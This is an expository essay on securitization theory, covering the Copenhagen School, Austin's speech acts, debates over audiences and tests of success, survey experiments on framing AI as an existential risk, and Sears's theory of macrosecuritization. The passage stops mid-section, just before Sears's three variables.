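# Securitization Theory and the Framing of AI as an Existential Threat

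## What does it mean to turn an issue into a security matter?

Securitization theory, which comes from the study of international relations, describes how a problem comes to be treated as a matter of security. It holds that this happens when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this. Measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of rights, then become acceptable. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory between the late 1980s and 1998 at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, and their approach is called the Copenhagen School. Other scholars have since used it to study migration, terrorism, epidemics and climate change. The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers, company heads and politicians now describe AI as a danger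 to the survival of nations or humanity, and some ask for exceptional measures in response.

### The quarrel over widening "security"

For most of the Cold War, scholars of security studied armies and weapons. Stephen Walt, a defender of that tradition, defined the field in 1991 as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes his definition as typical of the view that some dangers are threatening in themselves. During the 1980s a growing number of writers found this too narrow. Richard Ullman and Jessica Tuchman Mathews each wrote an article called "Redefining Security", and Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg wanted to base the concept on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Politicians also began to use the term more broadly. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, named environmental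 problems as threats to the security of citizens. By 1997, Baldwin's *The concept of security* described redefining security as "something of a cottage industry", with proposals covering human rights, drug traffic, epidemics, crime and social injustice. Baldwin complained that these writers mostly argued about what states should prioritize and paid little attention to the concept itself.

Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) had already made a sharper version of that complaint. Wæver thought that the people who wanted to widen security and the people they criticized both assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is better. They disagreed only about which issues to include, and he saw no natural end to that list. If security means that every need of every individual is safe, then every political problem is a security problem, and the word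 no longer distinguishes some problems from others.

Wæver also worried about the associations of the word "security", which has historically centred on defence and the state. Calling pollution a security problem invites the state to treat pollution roughly as it treats an enemy, which, he remarked, "is not always an improvement."

Wæver was willing to extend security beyond the military sector, because a state can lose its independence through economic or political pressure as well as through invasion. But he wanted to keep the particular character of a security problem: it is urgent, the state claims a right to use extraordinary means against it, and it might destroy the community's ability to decide anything else. If the state falls, its health and tax policies no longer matter. In 1995 he still held that security refers to the state. The later framework dropped that restriction, which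 made it possible to ask whether humanity can take the state's place.

### Austin's account of doing things with words

This left Wæver with what he called a simple question: what really makes something a security problem? He found his answer in the philosophy of language. In lectures given in 1955 and published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing anything, although philosophers had tended to treat sentences as true or false descriptions. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* repeats two of his examples, "I do" at a wedding and "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will. Someone who uses these words in the right setting thereby marries or makes a bequest. Austin called such utterances performatives.

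A performative is neither true nor false, but it fails without a recognized procedure and a speaker with the standing to carry it out. A passer-by who breaks a bottle against a hull and pronounces a name has not named the ship, because nobody authorized him to name it.

Austin then distinguished three things a person does in speaking. Suppose a man on the shore calls to a skater, "The ice is thin." Uttering a sentence with that meaning is the locutionary act. Warning her in saying it is the illocutionary act. Frightening her off the lake by saying it would be the perlocutionary act. If she hears, understands and carries on skating, he has still warned her, because shared conventions make his words a warning. Their effect on her depends on her nerves, how far she trusts him and much else he does not control.

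### Security as a speech act

Wæver first applied this to security in a 1989 working paper, *Security, The Speech Act*, and developed it in the 1995 chapter. He argued that saying "X is a threat to national security" is more like naming a ship than reporting a fact. By saying it, a representative of the state moves X into a special category and claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. In Wæver's words, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". In support, he quoted Thomas Hobbes's argument that whoever is responsible for peace and defence must also judge what endangers them and what to do about it. A critic who wants fundamental change is therefore playing against an opponent who can change the rules midway.

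Wæver drew on the case of Eastern Europe, where communist governments had tied public order to their own survival and regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially dangerous. Western governments had more support at home and worried mainly about Soviet arms. Anyone who wanted reform in the East had to ask for it without leading the regime to declare a security problem and send in the police. Wæver read the détente of the 1970s and 1980s as a long negotiation over what would trigger that response. West Germany accepted the status quo to take away the Eastern regimes' excuse for repression. He also read the human rights talks under the Helsinki Accords as talks about where ordinary contact ended and interference in a country's affairs began. He summed up the strategy as "less security, more politics!"

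In 1989 the mechanism stopped working. Wæver observed that the regimes collapsed from the centre. They had lacked legitimacy for decades and had put down earlier revolts, but this time nobody in the ruling circle wanted to call the country to order. He described this as the failure of a speech act, and thought economic decline was necessary for the collapse but not sufficient. The interpretation is attractive and the case illustrates the theory well, but the case is a rather weak test because the interpretation came after the event. Early in 1989 Wæver had written that the possibility of failure is part of what a security claim means, but he later conceded that he had not drawn the obvious conclusion.

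Wæver's 1995 chapter also explains why he wanted less security. He thought that security and insecurity, usually treated as opposites, share their most important feature, which is the presence of a security problem. They differ in whether anyone has an answer to it. In a third condition, people do not think about the issue in terms of security at all, and no amount of extra protection will bring that condition about.

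### The framework of 1998

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They accepted the wider agenda and divided it into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Traditionalists had objected that such a broad field would lose all coherence. Buzan and his coauthors replied that security is a particular kind of politics that can occur in any sector and is recognizable by its form, which has five elements.

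Securitization begins with a *securitizing actor*, the person or body that makes the claim. Presidents and ministers are the usual examples, but Baele and Thomson note that the 1998 list also includes bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The actor speaks on behalf of a *referent object*, the thing whose survival is said to be at stake, and the audience must see it as having a legitimate claim to survive. It is often a state, but it may be a national identity in the societal sector or an ecosystem in the environmental one. The actor then points to a *named threat*, which much of the later literature calls the "referent subject". The *audience* is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. They may be the public, a parliament, generals or fellow officials. In making the claim, the actor also demands *extraordinary measures*, actions outside the normal rules of politics.

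An actor who presents an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional action has made a *securitizing move*. Full securitization happens only when the audience accepts both the threat and the case for exceptional action. A speech that calls something an existential threat is therefore evidence only of a move. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because politicians and lobbyists make such moves all the time, and most of these moves leave the rules unchanged.

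An issue can be securitized without the government adopting emergency measures. In a passage quoted by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) require only that the claim of an existential threat gain enough resonance for such measures to be legitimate. An issue can therefore count as securitized in a country that has passed no emergency law, provided the audience would now accept one. This makes the concept more flexible but much harder to apply, since an observer has to judge what the audience would have tolerated.

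Requiring an audience also changes Wæver's original theory. In 1995 the utterance was the act, much as a warning is complete once someone has given it. In 1998 the act must also have an effect on other people, which is closer to frightening the skater off the ice. Thierry Balzacq, as summarized in E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security*, thinks the Copenhagen School conflated Austin's illocutionary and perlocutionary acts. Scholars still argue about who the audience is and how to tell whether it has agreed.

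### From private trouble to emergency, and back

The 1998 book places every public issue on a range. At one end, an issue is *non-politicized* when the state does not deal with it and nobody debates it. It becomes *politicized* when it enters public policy and requires government decisions and money, with the usual procedures and arguments. It becomes *securitized* when people accept it as a threat to survival that justifies going beyond those procedures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, illustrates the difference by comparing traffic with terrorism. Traffic kills many more people each year, but governments handle it through ordinary policy, while since September 2001 they have responded to terrorism with mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

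An issue can also stop being treated as a security matter. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) describes this process, *desecuritization*, as a shift "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining processes" of politics. Wæver had introduced the idea in his 1989 paper, where he gave it more space than securitization itself. The underlying problem can remain after desecuritization. Two countries may desecuritize a border dispute and still contest the border for another fifty years through lawyers and trade negotiators. The Copenhagen School generally prefers this outcome, though whether it is right to do so is a separate question from how the process works.

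Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde name three *facilitating conditions* that make a securitizing move likely to succeed. In a critique of securitization theory, Stritzel (2007) counts these conditions among the theory's basic components, along with the speech act, the actor and the audience.

The claim has to take the right form. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory chapter for students, describes the standard plot: a threat to existence, a point of no return after which nothing else will matter, and a way out if people act now. The chapter identifies all three elements in David Cameron's speech to the House of Commons on 2 December 2015, when he asked for military action in Syria against the Islamic State group. Cameron spoke of a fundamental threat to British security, told members they should not wait any longer, and presented the remaining question as how best to fight.

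The next condition is the speaker's standing. A prime minister with intelligence reports is more likely to be believed than a backbencher making the same claim, just as the person the shipyard appointed has the authority to name the ship. The last condition is that the threat involves something people already consider dangerous. Tanks massed on a frontier are easier to present as a threat than a statistical trend. Each of the three conditions makes success more likely, but none guarantees it.

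### A power plant and a missile

Gideon Futerman, who writes on existential risk, illustrated the whole sequence with an example in 2024. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills about ten of B's citizens a year. Hardly anyone would expect B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile into B and killed five people, B's government might seriously consider an air strike on the launch site, and other governments might understand. Yet the plant kills about twice as many people every year.

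In the missile case, B's president (the securitizing actor) goes on television that evening. She says that A (the threat) endangers the nation's survival as an independent country (the referent object). Five deaths do not literally endanger a country's existence, so she has to connect them to something larger by arguing that a state that lets others fire on its people will soon stop being a state. Parliament, the army and most of the public (the audience) accept this almost at once. B has securitized the attack, and its extraordinary measures might be an air strike, a call-up of reserves and censorship of the press.

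The power plant starts at the other end of the range, as a non-politicized issue, because nobody has connected the deaths with the smoke. Then doctors in the border towns publish their figures, newspapers take up the story, and B's environment ministry asks A to fit filters. The two governments haggle over who will pay. The issue is now politicized, and it may well stay that way for decades.

The president could go further and announce that A is poisoning the nation, that the border region will soon be uninhabitable and that B must destroy the plant while it still can. This would be a complete securitizing move, but it would almost certainly fail. She has the same standing as before, and the claim takes the correct form. The difficulty lies with the threat, because people die one at a time in hospital wards and no one can say for certain which patients the plant killed.

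It matters even more that A does not mean to kill anybody. In 1995 Wæver asked whether environmental damage belongs under security at all. He understood security as having always been about a contest of wills, in which one state tries to force another to give way. Environmental threats are generally unintentional, so they fall outside that contest, though they are no less serious. If the intentions in the example were different, the outcome might be too. If a leaked memorandum showed that A had chosen the site in order to drive B's people from the border, the same ten deaths could support a case for war. If the missile had strayed during an exercise, and A apologized within the hour and offered compensation, B might settle for an inquiry, and no securitization need take place. If the president made her speech first and the two governments agreed on the inquiry a month later, that would be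 desecuritization.

A sceptic can reply that the example proves less than it seems to, because one missile is evidence that more may follow, and perhaps an army. B may simply be reacting to that larger expected danger, which can be explained without a theory about speech. This is a strong objection, but the example still shows that the number of deaths cannot by itself settle what counts as a security matter. It leaves open how much of the remaining difference comes from the facts about missiles and how much from what leaders say about them. Copenhagen School theorists would answer that before a government can act on the missile, somebody has to conclude that it threatens the state's survival, and others have to accept that conclusion. That is correct, though in a case this clear, what leaders say may make little difference.

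### Constructed threats can be real

When securitization theorists say that people have constructed a threat, they mean that people chose to categorize something as a security matter, not that they made it up. After the attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, President François Hollande declared that France was at war, closed the question of whether these were crimes for the police to solve, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. E-IR treats this as a clear case of successful securitization and adds that calling it one does not mean denying that the Islamic State group existed or that it had organized attacks in Europe. The killings were a fact, but "war" was one of several possible names for them, and choosing it made some responses easier to justify than others.

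Wæver pointed out that a government that invokes security must also have the means to block the threat it has declared, such as enough troops to stop an invasion or enough loyal police to stop an uprising. He also thought that invoking security is risky, because a leader who stakes the country's sovereignty on stopping something and then fails loses more than the original dispute.

The theory also does not imply that the speaker is lying. A leader who sincerely presents an issue as a matter of survival makes the same move as one who does so cynically, to gain control of the issue. Wæver thought that this cynical use was hard to prevent.

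Some writers move from saying that a threat is constructed to saying that it is exaggerated. The E-IR chapter argues that the politics of terrorism magnifies the threat, and notes that groups such as the IRA killed more people in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s than Islamist terrorists had in the years before the chapter was published. The threat may be exaggerated, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence about actual harm. A reader could accept the analysis of Hollande's speech and still think that the state of emergency was proportionate. Conversely, a grave danger may never reach the security agenda because nobody with enough standing speaks up, or because the audience does not listen.

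The theory offers no way to tell these cases apart. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka explain that, for its adherents, an issue's security character comes from the exchange between actor and audience, not from objective features. This is slightly at odds with the facilitating condition about the features of the threat, under which material facts can help or hinder the speaker. On either reading, it is up to epidemiologists, engineers or intelligence analysts to determine whether a danger is real and how large it is, and an audience can accept a claim of existential threat long before they have an answer.

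## What makes a claim of existential threat succeed?

Most securitizing moves fail. Goddard and Krebs, two political scientists at American universities, gave examples in a blog post about why the theory has so few followers in the United States. American neoconservatives and structural realists insisted for some 25 years that conflict with China was inevitable, but for most of that time American politicians saw China more as an opportunity. The US military has repeatedly described climate change as a matter of national security, but this did little to persuade those who deny it, even though many of them are foreign policy hawks who supposedly defer to the military. Franklin Roosevelt struggled to convince a sceptical public that Germany was an imminent threat, while George W. Bush, a weaker orator, had far less trouble presenting the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a global war on American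 values.

These failures are hard to explain if saying "security" is itself the act, as Wæver argued in 1995. A president and a general have the standing to speak, and they know what form the claim should take. Goddard and Krebs think the theory's facilitating conditions explain too little. They also complain that nobody has settled whether a security claim works by frightening people, persuading them or silencing opponents. The difference matters because a frightened public may calm down after a month, whereas opponents who have merely gone quiet can speak up as soon as the leader looks weak.

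### Audience, context and power

Thierry Balzacq proposed the most influential revision of the theory in 2005. He objected that the Copenhagen School had reduced security to "a conventional procedure such as marriage or betting". A marriage is valid whether or not the guests approve, but Balzacq thought a securitizing actor was more like a campaigner who wants something from particular people. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, summarizes the alternative view that securitization is a strategic practice whose result depends on the circumstances, what the audience is already disposed to believe, and the power of both speaker and listeners. On this view, Roosevelt and Bush made similar claims to very different audiences, and Bush's had just watched the World Trade Center collapse on television.

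Stritzel developed the point about power in his 2007 critique. Besides the text of a claim and the existing discourse it draws on, he considers the speaker's *positional power*, meaning the influence over other people's beliefs that comes with a place in society. His example is the campaign against organized crime in the United States from the early 1950s to the late 1960s. Prohibition, rumours about murdered policemen and Hollywood films had already supplied the Thompson gun, the gangster suit and the Italian accent, so officials who called organized crime a national danger could use an existing image of the gangster. The main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, spent much of this period influencing the flow of information in the background, so a study of the public speeches alone would have missed it.

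If a few actors hold the power to define security, it is unclear in what sense the audience decides anything. A dictator can silence an audience, and from outside that silence looks much like acceptance. Stritzel adds that researchers often cannot tell which of several audiences matters, or when it has been persuaded. Some moves are never made because the would-be speaker has no chance, so the visible failures are only part of the total.

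Appealing to context has the drawback that it can explain almost anything. A researcher who already knows that a claim succeeded can usually find some earlier film, grievance or alliance to account for it. Vuori repeats a historian's warning that this is circular, because the scholar builds the context to fit the explanation. Stritzel deliberately leaves the question of which factor matters most, and when, to case studies, so his framework is more useful for describing a success than for forecasting one.

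### Images and routines

In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald (2008) argues that securitization theory is too narrow because it focuses on the speech of powerful people and the moment when they intervene, and considers only threats. People also learn what to fear from images, and he cites work on the television footage of 11 September and on the cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad that a Danish newspaper published in 2005. But he concedes that images fit the theory badly. An editor who prints a cartoon is not usually asking for emergency powers, and viewers can draw opposite conclusions from the same image.

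McDonald's objection to the focus on threats is partly political. Some people have discussed immigration in terms of the security of the immigrants themselves, but an analyst who counts only claims of danger will not count this as talk about security. He worries that scholars who study only what leaders declare end up confirming that leaders decide what security is.

Other writers put little weight on dramatic speech and argue that routine practices can securitize an issue without anyone announcing an emergency. For example, a border agency adds a name to a watch list, a bank's software flags a transfer, or an official asks for one more document. Jef Huysmans called such practices "little security nothings" because none is exceptional, although together they can amount to securitization. On this account, an issue can become a security matter through these practices while politicians are still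 arguing about it, so the failure of a public claim is weak evidence that the issue has not been securitized.

Wæver replied by asking how Huysmans could recognize these new forms as security at all. If nobody declares an exception, an observer needs some other way to distinguish a security measure from ordinary administration. Scholars who defend the focus on routines have not fully resolved this difficulty. Floyd (2016) recounts in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* that Huysmans himself criticized two scholars of counterterrorism, Louise Amoore and Marieke de Goede, for setting out to study routines but returning to the decisions of powerful office-holders.

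### The act and its effects

Vuori, by contrast, defends the speech act, using Austin's distinction between warning a skater and frightening her off the ice. A securitizing move has a force of its own because it can change the rights and duties surrounding an issue and the relationship between speaker and audience. Fear, belief and votes are effects of the move. An analyst can identify the force from the act alone but needs other evidence to establish the effects.

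A claim of existential threat can fail in two ways. The speaker may not perform the act at all, as when a passer-by declares a state of emergency, or may perform it without getting the desired result, as when a president declares one and convinces nobody. Vuori reserves Austin's term *felicity conditions* for the rules that make the act possible, and calls the circumstances that help or hinder it *facilitating* and *impeding factors*. He also argues that failed moves change the situation. An unheeded warning stays on the record, and the people who dismissed it may have to answer for that later.

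He also keeps the two apart because he wants to hold speakers to account, and if context produces securitization, nobody in particular is responsible for it. The distinction solves part of the puzzle, since an act can be complete without having its intended effect. It does not explain why Bush convinced Americans more easily than Roosevelt did, which would require evidence about the audience.

### Whose acceptance counts?

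In *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, Roe (2008) examined Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found more than one audience. The public could give Tony Blair's government "moral" support by agreeing that Iraq was a security issue, while Parliament could give "formal" support by agreeing to the extraordinary means of dealing with it. Roe considers Parliament's support more crucial, and he divides securitization into a stage of identification, when people recognize the threat, and a stage of mobilization, when they agree on what to do. The distinction fits the events of 2003 well, since enormous crowds marched through London against the war in February and the House of Commons voted for it a month later.

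Floyd would remove the approving audience from the theory. In her view, a securitizing move is a warning to an aggressor, a promise to protect the referent object, or both, and the audience is whoever receives the warning or promise. If the aggressor heeds the warning, the government has no need to act, so acceptance can prevent securitization. She also thinks that only those who can act on a threat, or order others to act, make securitizing moves. A pressure group that wants the government to act makes a "securitizing request". Most scholars use the word "move" more loosely, but her distinction is useful because a petition and a presidential order are different acts even when their wording is the same.

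### Rival tests of success

These disagreements produce different tests of whether a move has succeeded. Floyd shows that the 1998 book already uses more than one. In some passages acceptance or legitimacy is enough, while another includes emergency action among the components of securitization. Mark Salter later proposed that success requires a public debate, the audience's acceptance, and a new policy or new powers for the securitizing actor. Floyd objects that a government might have introduced the new policy anyway. Her own test requires the actor, or someone under the actor's orders, to change behaviour and to justify the change by citing the declared threat. The action can be quite ordinary, and the threat need not be existential.

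The example of the two countries with the power plant on their border shows how much the results of these tests can differ. Suppose B's president announces that smoke from A's plant endangers the nation's survival, and polls unexpectedly find that most citizens agree. She asks parliament for emergency powers to destroy the plant, and parliament refuses. She then orders customs officers to delay every lorry bound for the plant under existing inspection rules, and says this is to protect the nation from the smoke.

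| Test | What an observer looks for | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the threat | Citizens agree that the smoke endangers the nation | Success |
| Permission for measures | Parliament agrees to set normal rules aside | Failure |
| Extraordinary measures taken | The government acts outside normal rules | Failure |
| Salter's test | The president gains a new policy or new powers | Failure |
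| Floyd's test | Officials change what they do and the president cites the threat | Success |

In the case of Iraq, by contrast, much of the British public rejected the case for war, but Parliament approved it and the troops went in. Readers therefore learn little from a scholar's claim that someone "securitized" Iraq, migration, or AI unless they know which test of success applies.

Permission is closest to what the theory set out to explain, but it is the hardest to observe, especially where no parliament votes. Measures are easier to observe, though they may have other causes. Floyd therefore requires politicians to justify them by citing the threat, but politicians can do this for measures they already wanted. She accepts this and counts insincere cases as securitization too. Her test is also broad enough to include a lorry inspection, which makes it hard to distinguish security from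 any other policy that a minister defends by pointing to a danger.

### How good is the evidence?

The published research gives limited help in choosing between these accounts. In *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, Baele and Jalea (2023) found 171 articles in 15 leading international relations journals from 1995 to 2020 that mentioned securitization in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 89 were primarily theoretical and 82 had empirical content. Only 48 of the 82 followed a clearly identifiable method, and only 13 of those fully explained and justified how they used it. Three articles used quantitative methods.

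The imbalance toward theory partly reflects the choice of journals. Leading general journals tend to favor theory, and the review omits books and other journals, including area studies journals where Baele and Jalea noticed more applied work. They doubt that this explains the scale of the imbalance, which they attribute mainly to critical international relations scholars, who prize theory and sometimes treat an interest in methods with suspicion. *Security Dialogue* alone published 71 of the articles, while *International Security* published none.

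Ten of the 13 well-documented studies were qualitative, and the small number of quantitative papers is not a fault in itself. A more serious problem is that researchers who start with a famous success and work back to the speeches have no failures to compare it with, so they can't tell whether the speeches mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

Baele and Thomson (2017), in *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, argued that experiments could help explain when securitizing moves succeed or fail. An experimenter can show one randomly chosen group a security claim and another group the same facts without it, so any systematic difference between the groups comes from the claim. Historical cases rarely allow this comparison. For example, Americans heard Bush's speeches in the same week that they saw the September 11 attacks, so no one can now separate the effects of the speeches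 from those of the attacks.

### Leaders' speeches on Covid-19

The COVID-19 pandemic looked like a textbook case of securitization. Governments closed borders and confined people to their homes. Emmanuel Macron declared France to be at war, and King Abdullah II of Jordan, in military uniform, called every Jordanian a soldier. In *At war or saving lives?*, Baele and Rousseau (2023) analysed how Donald Trump and Boris Johnson spoke about the virus in the first months of the outbreak. They measured the frequency of 222 unambiguous security words, mapped which words occurred together, and read significant speeches closely. They also looked for words with a local meaning, which a fixed list misses. For example, "powerful chemical agent" sounds more alarming in Salisbury, where the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in 2018.

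Johnson and Trump both used surprisingly little security language, apart from a few widely reported spikes. Johnson used more of it than Trump, even though Trump's speeches centred on war metaphors and Johnson's on the need to "save lives". War metaphors are therefore a poor guide to how heavily a leader securitizes an issue overall.

Baele and Rousseau examine only the language, not the audience or the measures. Their finding fits poorly with the theory, because both countries went through lockdowns even though their leaders made limited use of security language. Perhaps a few dramatic speeches were enough, or perhaps people were persuaded mostly by the death counts and the scientific advisers. In the United States, state governors ordered most of the lockdowns, and the study does not cover their speeches. Covid-19 easily passes a test based on extraordinary measures, but passing it does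 not show that Trump's or Johnson's words made those measures acceptable.

### Security frames in survey experiments

Several experiments have tested what happens when someone presents climate change as a security problem. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) gave 1,850 respondents an appeal that stressed threats to either the environment or US national security, and attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Military and Republican sources could strengthen the appeal, which supports Balzacq and Stritzel on the importance of the speaker. Yet real generals have failed to convert climate sceptics. This may be because voters also hear replies to the generals, whereas a survey respondent reads a single message.

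The audience matters at least as much. In *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, Gainous and Merry (2021) compared three national security frames and found that one about dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect. The effects were negative among Democrats and positive among Republicans, so a speaker who uses such a claim to win over one party may lose some support in the other.

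Lindahl et al. (2026) asked people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden to judge identical policies framed as either climate mitigation or energy security. On average, the security framing did not significantly change support. Its effect varied with which crisis a respondent considered most important, so the framing could change who supported a policy even if the overall level of support stayed the same.

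*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports a 2015 American survey experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 61% when the survey described the weapons as protecting US soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when it described them as offensive and no more effective. Because the descriptions differed in effectiveness as well as purpose, the 20-point difference cannot be attributed to the protective frame alone. The experiment also presented AI as the means of protection, so it does not show how people respond when AI is the named threat.

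### Experiments on existential risk from AI

The best evidence on that question comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tests the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain for three online experiments between February and June 2024. Treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group read none.

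The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The effect is probably real but modest. In the third study, which offers the clearest comparison, respondents in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

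The results on whether existential headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms are mixed. In the first study, the headlines also increased the perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). The third study, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than the article's title makes.

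Even so, the finding concerns individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out that the finding does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister with one bill to introduce may have to choose between dangers that a survey respondent can worry about at the same time.

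Two smaller studies suggest that prior knowledge limits persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. These results are weak evidence about the wider public because the attendees chose to come and there was no control group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar attempt to persuade AI experts with readings on AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but not enough to establish that the readings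 had any effect.

### Why concern is not yet securitization

None of these AI results shows whether people would accept secrecy, emergency powers or suspended rights. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition and about support for AI policies, but their article focuses on how capable respondents thought AI was of causing various outcomes, and how likely and serious they thought those outcomes were. A respondent can rate extinction higher on these measures and still expect the government to address it through hearings and technical standards.

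Polls on AI mostly suggest that people support ordinary politics of this kind. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country experiment in which people chose between possible regulatory arrangements, found that respondents on average preferred safety to innovation, government to private authority, and international to national rules. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, which in the terms of the 1998 framework is support for politicizing AI.

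Public support for a stronger measure may also fail to bring it about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites 2023 polling in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction and about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development, but no government imposed the pause. If Roe is right about Iraq, the agreement of legislators and officials matters most, and none of these experiments sampled them. The experiments also exposed people to a claim for only a few minutes or an evening, whereas a securitizing actor has to keep an audience convinced through weeks of rebuttal from opponents, journalists and, for AI, companies with a great deal to lose.

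## Can humanity, rather than a nation, be the thing that is protected?

A president who says the nation is in danger has to persuade a parliament, an army and a public, most of whom already think of themselves as one people. Someone who says humanity is in danger has no comparable audience, because no world parliament can grant emergency powers and no world army can use them. The Copenhagen School therefore concentrated on states and nations for its first two decades.

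### Macrosecuritization

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) distinguish the level of individuals, the level of the whole international system, and a middle level of states, nations and other groups that regard each other as friends or enemies. The Copenhagen School had expected most securitization to happen at the middle level, because such groups can easily present one another as threats. Audiences are harder to persuade with claims about the survival of a single person or of everybody.

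Rivalry helps hold a nation together as a referent object, the thing to be protected. If country A moves troops to the border, people in country B have a reason to think of themselves as one people, and B's response has the same effect in A. Humanity has no rival group to unite it in this way. Viruses and climate change are not political rivals, and the people who might be to blame for them belong to the group that needs protecting.

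Buzan and Wæver nevertheless suspected that they had missed something above the middle level. They introduced the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization on a scale larger than the state, and used it with their older idea of a *security constellation*, a pattern of linked securitizations. During the Cold War, for example, a government fighting a local rebellion could describe the rebels as agents of world communism and ask Washington for weapons. Washington gained an ally and more evidence that the struggle was worldwide, even if the rebellion had started over land. In a note, Buzan and Wæver compare this with theories of hegemony, in which a dominant political project has to accommodate and assist other people's projects to absorb them.

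Governments can attach their own quarrels to a large threat that somebody else has declared. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (Vuori, 2024) connects China's domestic campaign against the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism with the American-led war on terror. Enemies can also help build the larger story. Buzan and Wæver observe that George W. Bush used the word "crusade" once after the 11 September 2001 attacks and quickly backed away from it, but Osama bin Laden cited it at least five times.

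Vuori lists four macrosecuritizations that scholars have proposed: the Cold War, the war on terror, opposition to nuclear weapons, and climate change. In the first two, leaders claimed to defend a civilization or a universal way of life, but they defended it against other people, so their audiences still had an enemy. The campaigns over nuclear weapons and the climate come closer to *humanity securitization*, in which the referent object is humankind as a whole. The Cold War and the war on terror did far more to change what governments spent and whom they fought, and having a human enemy is probably part of the reason.

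Universal claims can also divide the people who make them. Buzan and Wæver note that liberal democracies readily recognize each other as similar, whereas fascist states, which put their own ethnic nation first, do not. Communist states shared a belief that they spoke for everyone, but this was not enough to unite them, because each tended to regard itself as the only true representative of the cause.

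### Sears's "existential security"

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, developed the fullest theory of humanity securitization, beginning with a policy proposal. *Existential Security* (Sears 2020) addresses "anthropogenic existential threats", dangers of human origin that could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. The term covers nuclear war but not asteroid impacts. Sears found existing frameworks inadequate to these dangers because "human security" protects individuals and "national security" protects states. He also warned that treating the threats as matters of national security could make them worse.

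In Sears's alternative, existential security, the referent object is humankind and the core value is its survival. He wanted states and global institutions to provide protection over generations through mutual restraint, resilience and a broad range of capabilities. He kept the Copenhagen School's case for exceptional measures but changed what they were supposed to protect.

### Why the great powers decide

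In his doctoral dissertation, Sears asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary measures to protect humankind from threats to its existence, a pattern he called *macrosecuritization failure*. He attributed this to relations among the great powers. A UN secretary-general can announce that humanity is in danger, but no world body has both the authority to speak for humankind and the means to act on its behalf. Extraordinary measures become possible when the great powers agree on the threat. If they treat each other as the main danger, the claim that humanity is threatened fails, however many scientists or smaller states support it.

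Sears also proposed, unusually, that any state with the material capacity to destroy humanity is a great power. He counted the United States, Russia and China (Haydn Belfield, *Nathan Sears*, 2023).

According to this theory, two accounts of the same danger compete inside each great power. They differ over what should be protected (the referent object), what the threat is and what measures to take. Suppose physicists report that a new weapon could kill most people on earth. Under humanity securitization, the weapon is the threat, and governments should restrain one another and accept some limits on their sovereignty. The threat under national securitization is the rival who might build the weapon first. *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman's 2024 essay applying Sears's theory, associates the national version with military force and deterrence. The physicists' report supports both accounts, because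 a deadlier weapon strengthens the case both for joint control and for not letting an enemy own it alone. Sears thought that macrosecuritization fails when fear of the other state outweighs fear of the threat to everyone.

He named three variables that tip the contest.

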